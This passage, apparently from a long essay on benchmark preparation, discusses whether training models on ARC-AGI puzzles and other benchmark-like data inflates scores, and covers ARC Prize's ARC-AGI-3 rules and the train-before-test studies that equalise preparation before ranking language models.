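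An earlier version also learned to predict the input grids, including that fourth one. mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* justifies this by describing three hours of solving puzzles by hand. mvakde would form a guess about the rule from the examples, look at the test grid, and immediately correct the guess. A person who does that has learned something from the test input, so mvakde thought a program should be allowed to learn from it too. The later version dropped this step, partly to avoid the controversy.

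Critics also cited ARC Prize's principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". mvakde takes "test taker" to mean the human designer, who might otherwise build the answers in. That reading is strained, but it fits how ARC Prize behaves, since it has given prizes for test-time training and found no leakage in HRM. mvakde's view is harder to reconcile with the repository, where ARC Prize says the evaluation tasks are for models "that have never seen these tasks before". A model trained on the tasks' examples has already seen much of their content.

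The best criticism is that mvakde's network trains on all the evaluation puzzles before answering any of them, which nobody else gets to do. mvakde concedes that this is valid, and tested it by training a separate network on each puzzle. The score fell to 20%, which matches that of CompressARC, a prize-winning program by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu. According to ARC Prize (2025), CompressARC starts from random settings and learns from one puzzle only. All the scores below are for ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set.

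| Solver | Puzzles it learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The one it is answering | 20% |
| mvakde's transformer, one puzzle at a time | The one it is answering | 20% |
| HRM, as retrained by ARC Prize | All 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM, as published | Evaluation, training and ConceptARC puzzles | 41% |
| mvakde's transformer | Evaluation and training puzzles, with others added | 44% |

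As far as anyone has shown, none of these solvers cheated. But a program that learns from hundreds of puzzles together has an easier task than one that gets each puzzle in isolation, and the harder task is closer to what ARC was built to measure. After the first round of criticism, mvakde came to a similar view, took the large language models off the chart, and compared the transformer only with solvers that train in a similar way.

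### Unprepared rivals

The LessWrong poster withdrew the charge of cheating, but the main objection to the fair-use view remains. Training on the split can be within the rules and still produce a score that can't fairly be compared with those of models that didn't prepare for the benchmark.

Readers also compared o3 with people. In December 2024, in a passage Willison quoted on his blog, Chollet predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on the next version of ARC "with no training". The average person in ARC Prize's sample scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, but those people had not prepared, and each task was solved by at least two of them. ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to give humans and machines the same test, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". Anyone who has worked through 300 ARC puzzles has picked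 up some strategy, but ARC Prize can control only what happens during the test.

Defenders reply that nobody can produce a clean model to serve as the baseline, because every company trains on different data and the ARC puzzles have been online for years. ARC Prize found good evidence for this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It sends puzzles to models as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning. In ARC's usual display, 3 is green. That choice of colour is arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked it out from the puzzle. Chollet and colleagues inferred that ARC data was well represented in Gemini's training, but couldn't say whether Google had intended this.

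The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the unlabelled models compared with o3 had no exposure to ARC, or who demands proof that a model has never seen an ARC puzzle. But it doesn't show that all exposure helps equally. A model trained on a web crawl containing some ARC files probably didn't get the same amount of help as one trained on 300 puzzles with a grader. The lack of a perfect baseline is a reason to find out how much exposure each model had, and researchers who have measured the effect of such training find that it can change which model scores higher.

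The reply is weakest on the comparison between o3 and people. People bring years of experience to an ARC puzzle, but that experience comes from the ordinary world, and ARC's designers allowed for it. The volunteers hadn't practised extensively on ARC puzzles beforehand. The comparison would still be fair if the 300 puzzles had taught o3 only the format, which a volunteer picks up from a minute of instructions, but nobody has shown that this is all o3 learned from them.

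The hidden test may also be too weak a check to support the fair-use view. Chollet and colleagues now think a model can overfit even to a private set if the private tasks are similar enough to the public ones and the model has trained on enough public data.

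## The view that preparing for a benchmark is targeting it

Other people think that preparing a model for a test of general ability defeats the purpose of the test, even if the rules allow it. Their best source is *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC, in which Chollet (2019) argued that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. Both methods can raise the score without making the system better at unfamiliar tasks.

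Chollet imagines an extreme case, a table of stored situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar stored one and copies its action. It hardly generalises, yet with unlimited examples it could play any video game well, because some stored situation would always be close enough. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of them, OpenAI Five, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players at a version of the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of its more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

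Built-in knowledge can mislead in the same way. If an engineer solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution into a program, the program will get that question right, but the engineer did the reasoning.

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence expresses this view as a ratio. Leaving out its weights and averages, a system's intelligence on a task is its skill multiplied by the task's generalization difficulty (roughly, how much the task demands beyond what the training covered), divided by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. The same skill on the same task therefore counts for less if the system had more knowledge or experience to draw on. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a real model, and Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical. But it explains why people with this view want to know how a model was prepared as well as how high it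 scored.

Chollet does not object to training a model for a task when people only want skill at that task. This defence fits GPT-4's training on mathematics problems better than o3's training on ARC puzzles. Some readers reject his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written partly as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Anyone who shares that doubt may care less about how a model acquired its abilities.

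### New to the developer as well as the system

Machine learning researchers usually say that a system generalizes if it can handle situations it hasn't encountered before. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization and thinks it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a programmer studies a thousand photographs and writes rules by hand for telling cats from dogs. The finished program may do very well on those photographs, and they all count as new because it has never processed them, even though the programmer studied every one. Chollet's developer-aware generalization counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developer has encountered it, which in effect treats the developer as part of the system.

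Chollet therefore wanted a test of general ability to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers know. He also wanted the test to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance", and advised designers to avoid tasks that developers can generate at will.

Yet ARC came with 400 tasks to practise on. Chollet meant them mainly as a development set for programmers and a mock test for people, and didn't expect practice on them to improve people's scores, but said this needed testing. The design relied on the hidden tasks being so varied that practice on other puzzles wouldn't help much. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because a developer might reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Chollet also thought that ARC tasks weren't well suited to being generated by a program.

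Read literally, the 2019 paper gives no grounds for condemning OpenAI for training o3 on 300 of those tasks, because the semi-private tasks were still new to the model and, as far as anyone knows, to OpenAI. The paper is much more critical of developers who raise a score by training on large amounts of practice material. In 2019 that looked impractical for ARC, but by 2024 competitors could download 400,000 extra puzzles.

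### Practising on millions of puzzles

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to prepare for ARC Prize's older benchmarks at very large scale. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in ARC's style. The model attempts them, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks the answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning from the verified solutions and repeats the process with the improved model. ARC Prize thinks this could produce millions of lookalike tasks.

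Suppose a hidden puzzle requires blue shapes to move to the top of the grid while the others stay in place. A model trained only on the public training split has to infer this rule from the puzzle's examples. If a model has been trained on puzzles in which shapes fall, shapes move left until they hit a wall, or only red shapes fall, it just has to recognise another variation. It gets the same score with much less of the adaptation that ARC was supposed to measure.

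Keeping the test secret does little to prevent this, because the developer doesn't need to see the hidden tasks. If the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a very large collection of imitations of the public tasks will include tasks close to most of the hidden ones. According to ARC Prize, earlier models could not have exploited this as well because they could only recall and blend patterns from their training data. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat further from what they have practised, so the practice tasks don't have to match the hidden ones as closely.

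ARC Prize believes this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". When it first made the claim, in its review of the 2025 competition, it said it could not tell which and wasn't sure how much the overfitting had helped. In the 2026 paper, it gave the same piece of evidence but left out both admissions.

Building a generator of ARC puzzles is a deliberate choice, but some preparation for ARC could be incidental. A company that generates all kinds of grid puzzles to improve a model's reasoning may cover a lot of ARC without thinking about it.

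### Gemini's colours

ARC Prize's evidence was the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids only as numbers but used ARC's colour names, green for 3 and magenta for 6. Two correct matches are unlikely to be luck. The names also don't match the most familiar convention, the standard colour codes for computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC's colours in training.

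But the model could have learned which colour each number stands for without practising many puzzles. Anyone who writes a program to display ARC grids has to list the colours in order, and plenty of such code is public. Blog posts and papers also describe the puzzles with both numbers and colour names. A model trained on enough of this material might associate 3 with green without being any better at solving the puzzles.

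Gemini might have written the same line whether Google had generated a million imitation puzzles or only crawled the web. The colours in it also don't show how much the exposure raised Gemini's score. Researchers could investigate this by shuffling the numbers, so that 3 no longer stood for green, and seeing whether the model did worse. The puzzles would be just as hard for a solver new to ARC, so a drop would suggest that Gemini relied on the familiar presentation. An unchanged score would be less informative, because developers who train on ARC often recolour the grids for extra practice.

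There is good evidence that Gemini knew ARC, but weak evidence that lookalike tasks had inflated its score. ARC Prize's larger argument depends more on how easily a company could build such a training loop than on any sign that a company did.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but must work out the rules and the goal without being told them. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. A model that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

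ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show how close models are to human-level general intelligence. It therefore tries to discount score increases from "direct targeting", which it divides into two kinds of overfitting.

Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer uses knowledge of particular public environments to build a system and then tests it on those same environments. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying human players' moves but would be useless on any other game.

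Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, without knowing which games are in the test. The developer might train a model on many lookalike games or write strategies into the harness. The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it sets what the model receives as input, what it keeps in memory and what it may use.

By these definitions, OpenAI's use of 300 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles was at most mild domain-specific overfitting. It would have been task-specific overfitting only if the disputed 75% had included public evaluation tasks.

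### How ARC Prize changed the test

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 environments, which it called a demonstration set. It kept 110 hidden, 55 of them semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which is roughly right if you count only one of its two hidden sets.

It also built the hidden games to differ from the public ones. The public games are easier and leave out many of the hidden games' mechanics, so a developer who generates a million variations of the 25 public games may be practising for the wrong test. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Chollet had made a similar proposal in 2019, which was to train a system on one game and then test how quickly it learned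 related games that its developers had never seen.

ARC Prize says it will never put public-set scores on its official leaderboard. It also intends to focus on systems "that have not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3" and that customers can reach through a general-purpose API. Under the rules it set at release, every model gets the same short prompt, with no tools and no harness made for the benchmark. Developers who use such a harness can post their results on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default.

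A comparison from July 2026 shows why ARC Prize excluded public scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings that help the model remember its earlier work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the record of 30.2% set by Anthropic's Opus 5. But Sol's official score, which came from the hidden games, was 7.8%, a little over half of its score on the public games with the same harness. If the Opus 5 record also came from the hidden games, as it should have under ARC Prize's rules, the article compared a score on an easier test with one on a harder test.

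The rules are much weaker on training. A company could train a model on a million imitation games, sell access to it through an ordinary API, and let ARC Prize test it with the standard prompt. ARC Prize would have no obvious way to tell that the model had been specially prepared. It promises to discount targeting only "to the extent possible", and it probably can't promise more.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

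ARC Prize tested how well special preparation carries over to new games, using harnesses instead of training. It hired researchers to build general harnesses for three public environments and then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves.

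Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without it.

Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game, scoring 97.1%, and failed on another. These results don't quite support ARC Prize's conclusion that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. They are still a good reason to keep harness scores off the main leaderboard, because the result could depend heavily on which games were in the test.

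The Duke harness may also have helped for reasons mostly unrelated to ARC. A long game produces more grids than fit in a model's context, and a tool for searching old records would help with many other tasks. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that ARC Prize refused all harnesses even though they were the obvious next step for problems of this kind. OpenAI made a related complaint in July, when it found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn.

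The Decoder reports that Chollet then drew a clearer line. He still bars harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he allows general API settings if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. This is a sensible test of targeting. Outsiders can largely apply it because they can read a published harness and see which settings a company sells, though they can't inspect a frontier model's training data in the same way.

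### Chollet's forecast and GPT-6 Astra

Chollet expected the AI companies' choices to affect how long ARC-AGI-3 would last. In two remarks quoted by commenters on the forum Hacker News, Chollet expected in February 2026 that models would saturate the benchmark in about a year, but warned that scores would rise fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". That accusation about ARC-2 is blunter than the one in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper two months later, where ARC Prize left open whether the overfitting was intentional.

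The second remark came in September, after ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra at up to 99.9%. Chollet recalled predicting about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted", and said progress had been about twice as fast as expected. In the quoted passage, Chollet treats this as a sign of how quickly AI is improving and doesn't suggest that OpenAI targeted the benchmark.

The speed of improvement on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether heavy preparation caused it. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out, and Astra nearly saturated it about six months later. Heavy preparation could explain that, but so could a much better model, or a mixture of the two along with more favourable settings.

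Neither ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nor OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states whether the model trained on the 25 public environments or on imitations of them. The closest statement is a footnote in which OpenAI says that its changes to two harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The footnote is about how OpenAI ran the test and does not deny that OpenAI trained the model for it.

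With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, against the 7.8% that OpenAI lists for Sol. If a general improvement in reasoning caused this jump, other scores should have jumped too, and some did. OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra beat Sol by only 0.3 points. Targeting would produce an unusually large jump on one benchmark, but so would a large improvement in acting step by step in unfamiliar settings, and OpenAI does advertise large gains in operating computers.

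Training on the 25 public games alone probably couldn't have produced Astra's score, given how much ARC Prize changed the hidden ones. Training on a huge and varied collection of invented games might have contributed a lot. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize confirms this or rules it out in those two documents.

### Objections to calling it targeting

One objection is that outsiders can't observe intent. OpenAI's Garg said the o3 team didn't have ARC in mind when it designed the model, and nobody outside the company can check this. ARC Prize makes the problem worse by describing domain-specific overfitting in terms of systems "created specifically" to play its games, because that phrase also depends on intent.

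People who hold this view can ignore purpose, because Chollet's ratio has no term for it. A million practice puzzles make a score less impressive whether the company generated them to beat ARC or to teach a model about shapes. But "targeting" is an awkward word for this, because in ordinary English nobody targets something by accident. That objection works well against accusations of bad faith, but it is much weaker against doubts about what the score means. Critics also need to know how much the model practised, which companies seldom disclose.

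A more difficult objection is that a frontier model is trained on so much of the public internet, and on so many synthetic tasks, that almost any benchmark will resemble something in its training data. If a company prepares its model for everything, it seems arbitrary to complain that the preparation included ARC.

ARC Prize accepts part of this, saying that reasoning models can already automate work in a domain if they know enough about it and have a reliable way to check answers. But it thinks people can reason well about subjects they know little about, while models are good mainly where somebody has paid for the data and the checking. On that account, broad training adds separate skills, and it could keep adding them without making the model better at anything else.

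Testing a model's unprepared ability requires a kind of problem that no company had reason to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 came close to that at its release. Its low scores then are some of the best evidence for ARC Prize's position, although OpenAI's experiment with Sol later suggested that the harness had held the models back. Six months later, every company knew the format and had 25 examples to imitate. A benchmark probably measures unprepared ability most cleanly in its first weeks, and a high score after that is harder to interpret.

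Finally, people practise for tests too, and a student who works through old exam papers hasn't cheated. Exams mostly cover material that students are supposed to learn, so practising for them is part of learning it. But Chollet points out that psychologists assume people haven't practised for intelligence tests, which ARC deliberately resembles.

ARC Prize tried to hold people to the same standard. It recruited 486 members of the public, gave each game to ten of them, and allowed each person one attempt per game. It kept only the games that at least two people solved completely. It compares a fair test of a model to watching someone walk into its testing centre for the first time. But participants got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, so by the last one they knew the controls and had some idea what kinds of tricks to expect.

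The human baseline therefore includes a little practice with the format. If any familiarity counted as targeting, ARC Prize would have to throw out most of its human results too. A model that had tried a handful of the public games would have had roughly as much practice as those participants had near the end of a session, while a model trained on a million imitations of the games would have had far more.

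## The view that it is a confound to be equalised

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, recommend giving all language models the same practice for a test before scoring any of them. They object that some developers prepare their models much more than others, so a ranking reflects both how good the models are and how much they practised. Statisticians call a hidden difference like this a confound, because it changes the result and readers can mistake it for what the test measures. The researchers don't think it is wrong for a developer to prepare a model for a test.

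### Preparation that nobody can forbid

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks in training a model, short of using the test items. OpenAI's use of GSM8K training problems for GPT-4 would count, but so would much less direct methods. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instruction data, such as questions with good answers, into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their pretraining data partly by testing which mixtures led to the best benchmark scores, a method that doesn't require any benchmark questions in the training data.

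Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can effectively detect, forbid or discourage such training. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. But the organisers only allowed it, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want the evaluator to give every model the same training before testing it.

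### The 56 models

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, to find out how much preparation matters. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model was tested on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

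They divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe practices like those of Qwen and StableLM in their technical reports. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. A plain comparison of old and new would have been unfair, since developers also spend different amounts of computing power on their models. The study therefore estimates how much newer models lead at equal computing power, using this equation:

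A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is the computing power used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data.
- c_e is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the "max" term is zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with log C after that point.
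- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four possible answers.

The full version adds a term for random noise. Apart from this noise, if two models have the same C and only one is newer, their scores differ by θ. The estimate of θ is 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, so the newer model leads by about 7 and 19 percentage points.

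Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, going through it three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from chance. The older models had improved a lot, some from the level of random guessing to well above it, while the newer ones had improved much less.

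The scores might instead be equal because heavy fine-tuning on mediocre material lowered good models to the level of the others. Some models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, did get worse at first, and the researchers had to retrain them with a lower learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. To check this explanation, they gave the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older ones with their original settings. The newer models still didn't pull ahead. Models with more pretraining still scored higher after fine-tuning, and the equation fitted the scores better than before, so fine-tuning had not made all models alike.

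### Making old models look new

The date split can't prove that preparation caused the lead, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the lead in older models. They chose those with at least as much pretraining as the smallest newer model, left one copy of each unchanged, and trained a second copy on the practice material for one pass.

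| Comparison | Gap on MMLU, in points | Gap on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after further equal tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone produced a slightly bigger lead than the real one. That makes sense because every model in the practised group had trained on the test task, while some of the newer models may not have. The last row matters to anyone who wants to use the method, because the researchers knew exactly which models had an advantage and equal tuning removed it.

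This is good evidence that preparation can account for the whole lead. I am less sure that it does so in every model, and the study doesn't show what any particular company did.

The adjustment also makes recent progress look smaller. After equal tuning, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of training computing power shrank sixfold. Newer models still have a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computing power to train, but it is much cheaper to run because it has 8 billion parameters rather than 70 billion.

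### The same questions in another format

Newer models might also have done well on MMLU because its questions had leaked into their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. ARC Challenge (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles) is a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

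Evaluators usually score both with a "cloze" method, which checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In MMLU, the prompt instead lists the four answers and the model has to pick one. Picking from a list is a skill in itself, and small models have a strong tendency to pick A whatever the question.

The researchers scored all the models on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in the usual way, then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format.

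| Gap between newer and older models, in points | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple choice after equal tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Only the multiple-choice gaps in the middle row are statistically significant. If newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led under cloze scoring too. In the reverse experiment, scoring MMLU by the cloze method also shrank the newer models' lead, to under one point. So the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

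Unfamiliarity can even hide an ability completely. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until they reached about the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters). Researchers call such a sudden appearance of a skill "emergence". After 64,000 practice examples, emergence occurred at about the scale of Pythia 410M (410 million parameters). The smaller models could apparently learn to score above chance with a little practice, but their original scores did not show this.

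### How two models can swap places

In this invented example, a model's score is the sum of its underlying ability and its familiarity with the kind of task, and familiarity can add at most 20 points. The developer of one model, Alder, has used many similar questions in training, while the developer of another, Birch, has used few.

| | Ability | Familiarity before | Score before | Familiarity after | Score after |
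|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 18 | 68 | 20 | 70 |
| Birch | 56 | 5 | 61 | 20 | 76 |

Alder leads Birch by seven points when an evaluator tests both models as released. The evaluator then trains both on the same large set of practice questions. Alder gains only two points because it had little left to learn about the format. Birch gains 15 and overtakes it.

The example works only because familiarity has a ceiling and both models reach it. If the practice had added ten points to each, Alder would have won 78 to 71. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that they need this assumption, which they call saturation. Their evidence is that the older models caught up, which suggests that those models had received enough practice.

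Equal tuning changes how real models rank. In the preprint version of the study, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) report that it moved a model by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of all 56 models, and by as many as 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16.

Someone who wants to use a model without training it further should still choose Alder, because it gives more correct answers. Comparing models after equal preparation is more useful to someone who plans to adapt the model anyway, or who wants to know which developer has found a better way to build models.

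### What this means for a training split

The questions used to prepare models for MMLU came from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, but training on them still raised the older models' MMLU scores by nearly nine points on average. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on a benchmark substantially without training on that benchmark's public training split.

This is awkward for ARC Prize's "tuned" label, which referred only to ARC's own training tasks. A model trained on thousands of grid puzzles from other sources would have had no label, though it might have been better prepared than a model that had one. Readers are likely to take the label as a measure of preparation, but it shows only whether a model was trained on ARC's tasks.

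The GSM8K result is harder to apply to the o3 dispute. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can treat the resulting gain as a confound because they are comparing equally prepared models, but someone who needs help with a calculation has no reason to discount it.

Readers also can't use the study to work out how many points o3 gained from its 300 puzzles, because the study's models were much weaker than o3, the tasks were different, and the amounts of practice were far larger. But the study suggests a more practical experiment than retraining o3 without the puzzles. OpenAI could have added the same 300 puzzles to o1's training and then compared the two models. If o1's score had risen close to o3's, readers would have known that much of the difference on the chart came from preparation.

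That experiment would have made the comparison between o1 and o3 fairer, but it wouldn't have satisfied Chollet, because both models would then have been trained on the benchmark's kind of task. The method also works badly if one company has trained its model on millions of similar tasks and the evaluator has only the public ones, because the other models may never catch up. The preprint concedes that proprietary practice data could be difficult to correct for.

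### Rankings that agree with each other

In a larger follow-up, the same group gave the method a name, train-before-test, and used each benchmark's own training set for the practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which meant producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. (Guanhua Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who wrote about train-test overlap.)

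The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how much different benchmarks agree about which models are better. For two benchmarks, tau is the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It averaged 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as released and 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

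The order of the models across benchmarks after fine-tuning seems to have existed beforehand, rather than being imposed by the fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the base models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have seen. The resulting ranking matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning quite closely, with an average tau of 0.78.

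I have two reservations about the follow-up. First, the researchers dropped six benchmarks because fine-tuning on them behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have made the method look more reliable than it is. Second, after equal preparation, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with pretraining compute, so a benchmark may be unnecessary if it mostly reflects the size of the training run.

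Guanhua Zhang and colleagues present the results as a measure of "model potential" and don't want to abolish ordinary testing. In the plain-language account *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) recommends ordinary leaderboards to people who want a model that works immediately, and the new rankings to people who will fine-tune one on their own data. The group publishes the new rankings on a leaderboard called LM-Harmony.

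Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the essay that announced a book of the same name, gives a broader reason to care about rankings. Model rankings carried over from one image dataset to another, though scores never did so well. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size, and when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In those experiments, every design learned from the same images. Language models don't share their training data, and fine-tuning them all on the same material restores a little of that consistency without the expense of retraining them from scratch.

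According to the publisher's summary, Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, listed publication date 6 October 2026) that benchmarks influence how developers train their models, which complicates direct comparison. On this account, preparing for a benchmark is a normal result of people caring about it.

### Choosing the practice material

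An evaluator who wants to prepare every model equally must choose what data to train them on, and that choice can change the scores substantially. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. The paper also notes that MMLU's training set is mostly reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge, and that many benchmarks have no training set.

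Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning. It then attempts the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The solved example can be essential. On a benchmark of medical cases, one model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the training rewarded only consistency.

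Wang and Heckel used the method to compare base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions of the larger of the two base models led it by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. One Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. That drop suggests the published scores came from somewhat different test conditions, so I wouldn't attribute the whole change to familiarity. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still had a consistent lead after equal preparation.

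Training on the test questions will remind some readers of the argument over mvakde's ARC solver. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were very close. Their method does not suit tasks like programming, where the most common answer is a poor indicator of the correct one.

### Cost and closed models

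Preparing models equally takes a lot of compute. In the original study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, Nvidia processors widely used for AI, while testing took about 400. Wang and Heckel measured the compute needed to evaluate one very small model on GSM8K. With ordinary fine-tuning, the evaluation took 32 times as much compute as a direct test, and with their own method it took 6.6 times as much. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed. That is reasonable, but someone would still have to provide the compute for fine-tuning.

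The evidence is also old for this field. All but one of the 56 base models date from between October 2022 and June 2024, and no model on the newer side of the split had more than 20 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models, and evidence of the same problem on five harder benchmarks. But none of these studies applied the method to a frontier model trained with the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. Bringing an unprepared model up to the level of one trained that way may take far more practice.

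The biggest obstacle is access, because an evaluator can fine-tune a model only if its developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. Some commercial developers make this difficult. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues say that in such cases "the problem is with the model provider". They may be right, but ARC Prize tests commercial models through an API and can't fine-tune them on 300 practice puzzles first unless the company agrees. To allow for differences in preparation, it has to ask the company what was in the training data.

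## The view that disclosure is what matters

Some researchers think developers may train on benchmark data as long as they disclose it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, write that "using benchmarks to enhance capabilities is acceptable", and object only when developers don't document it. They accept that a model trained on a benchmark's training split may look better at new problems than it is, but on this view readers can allow for that if they know about the training.

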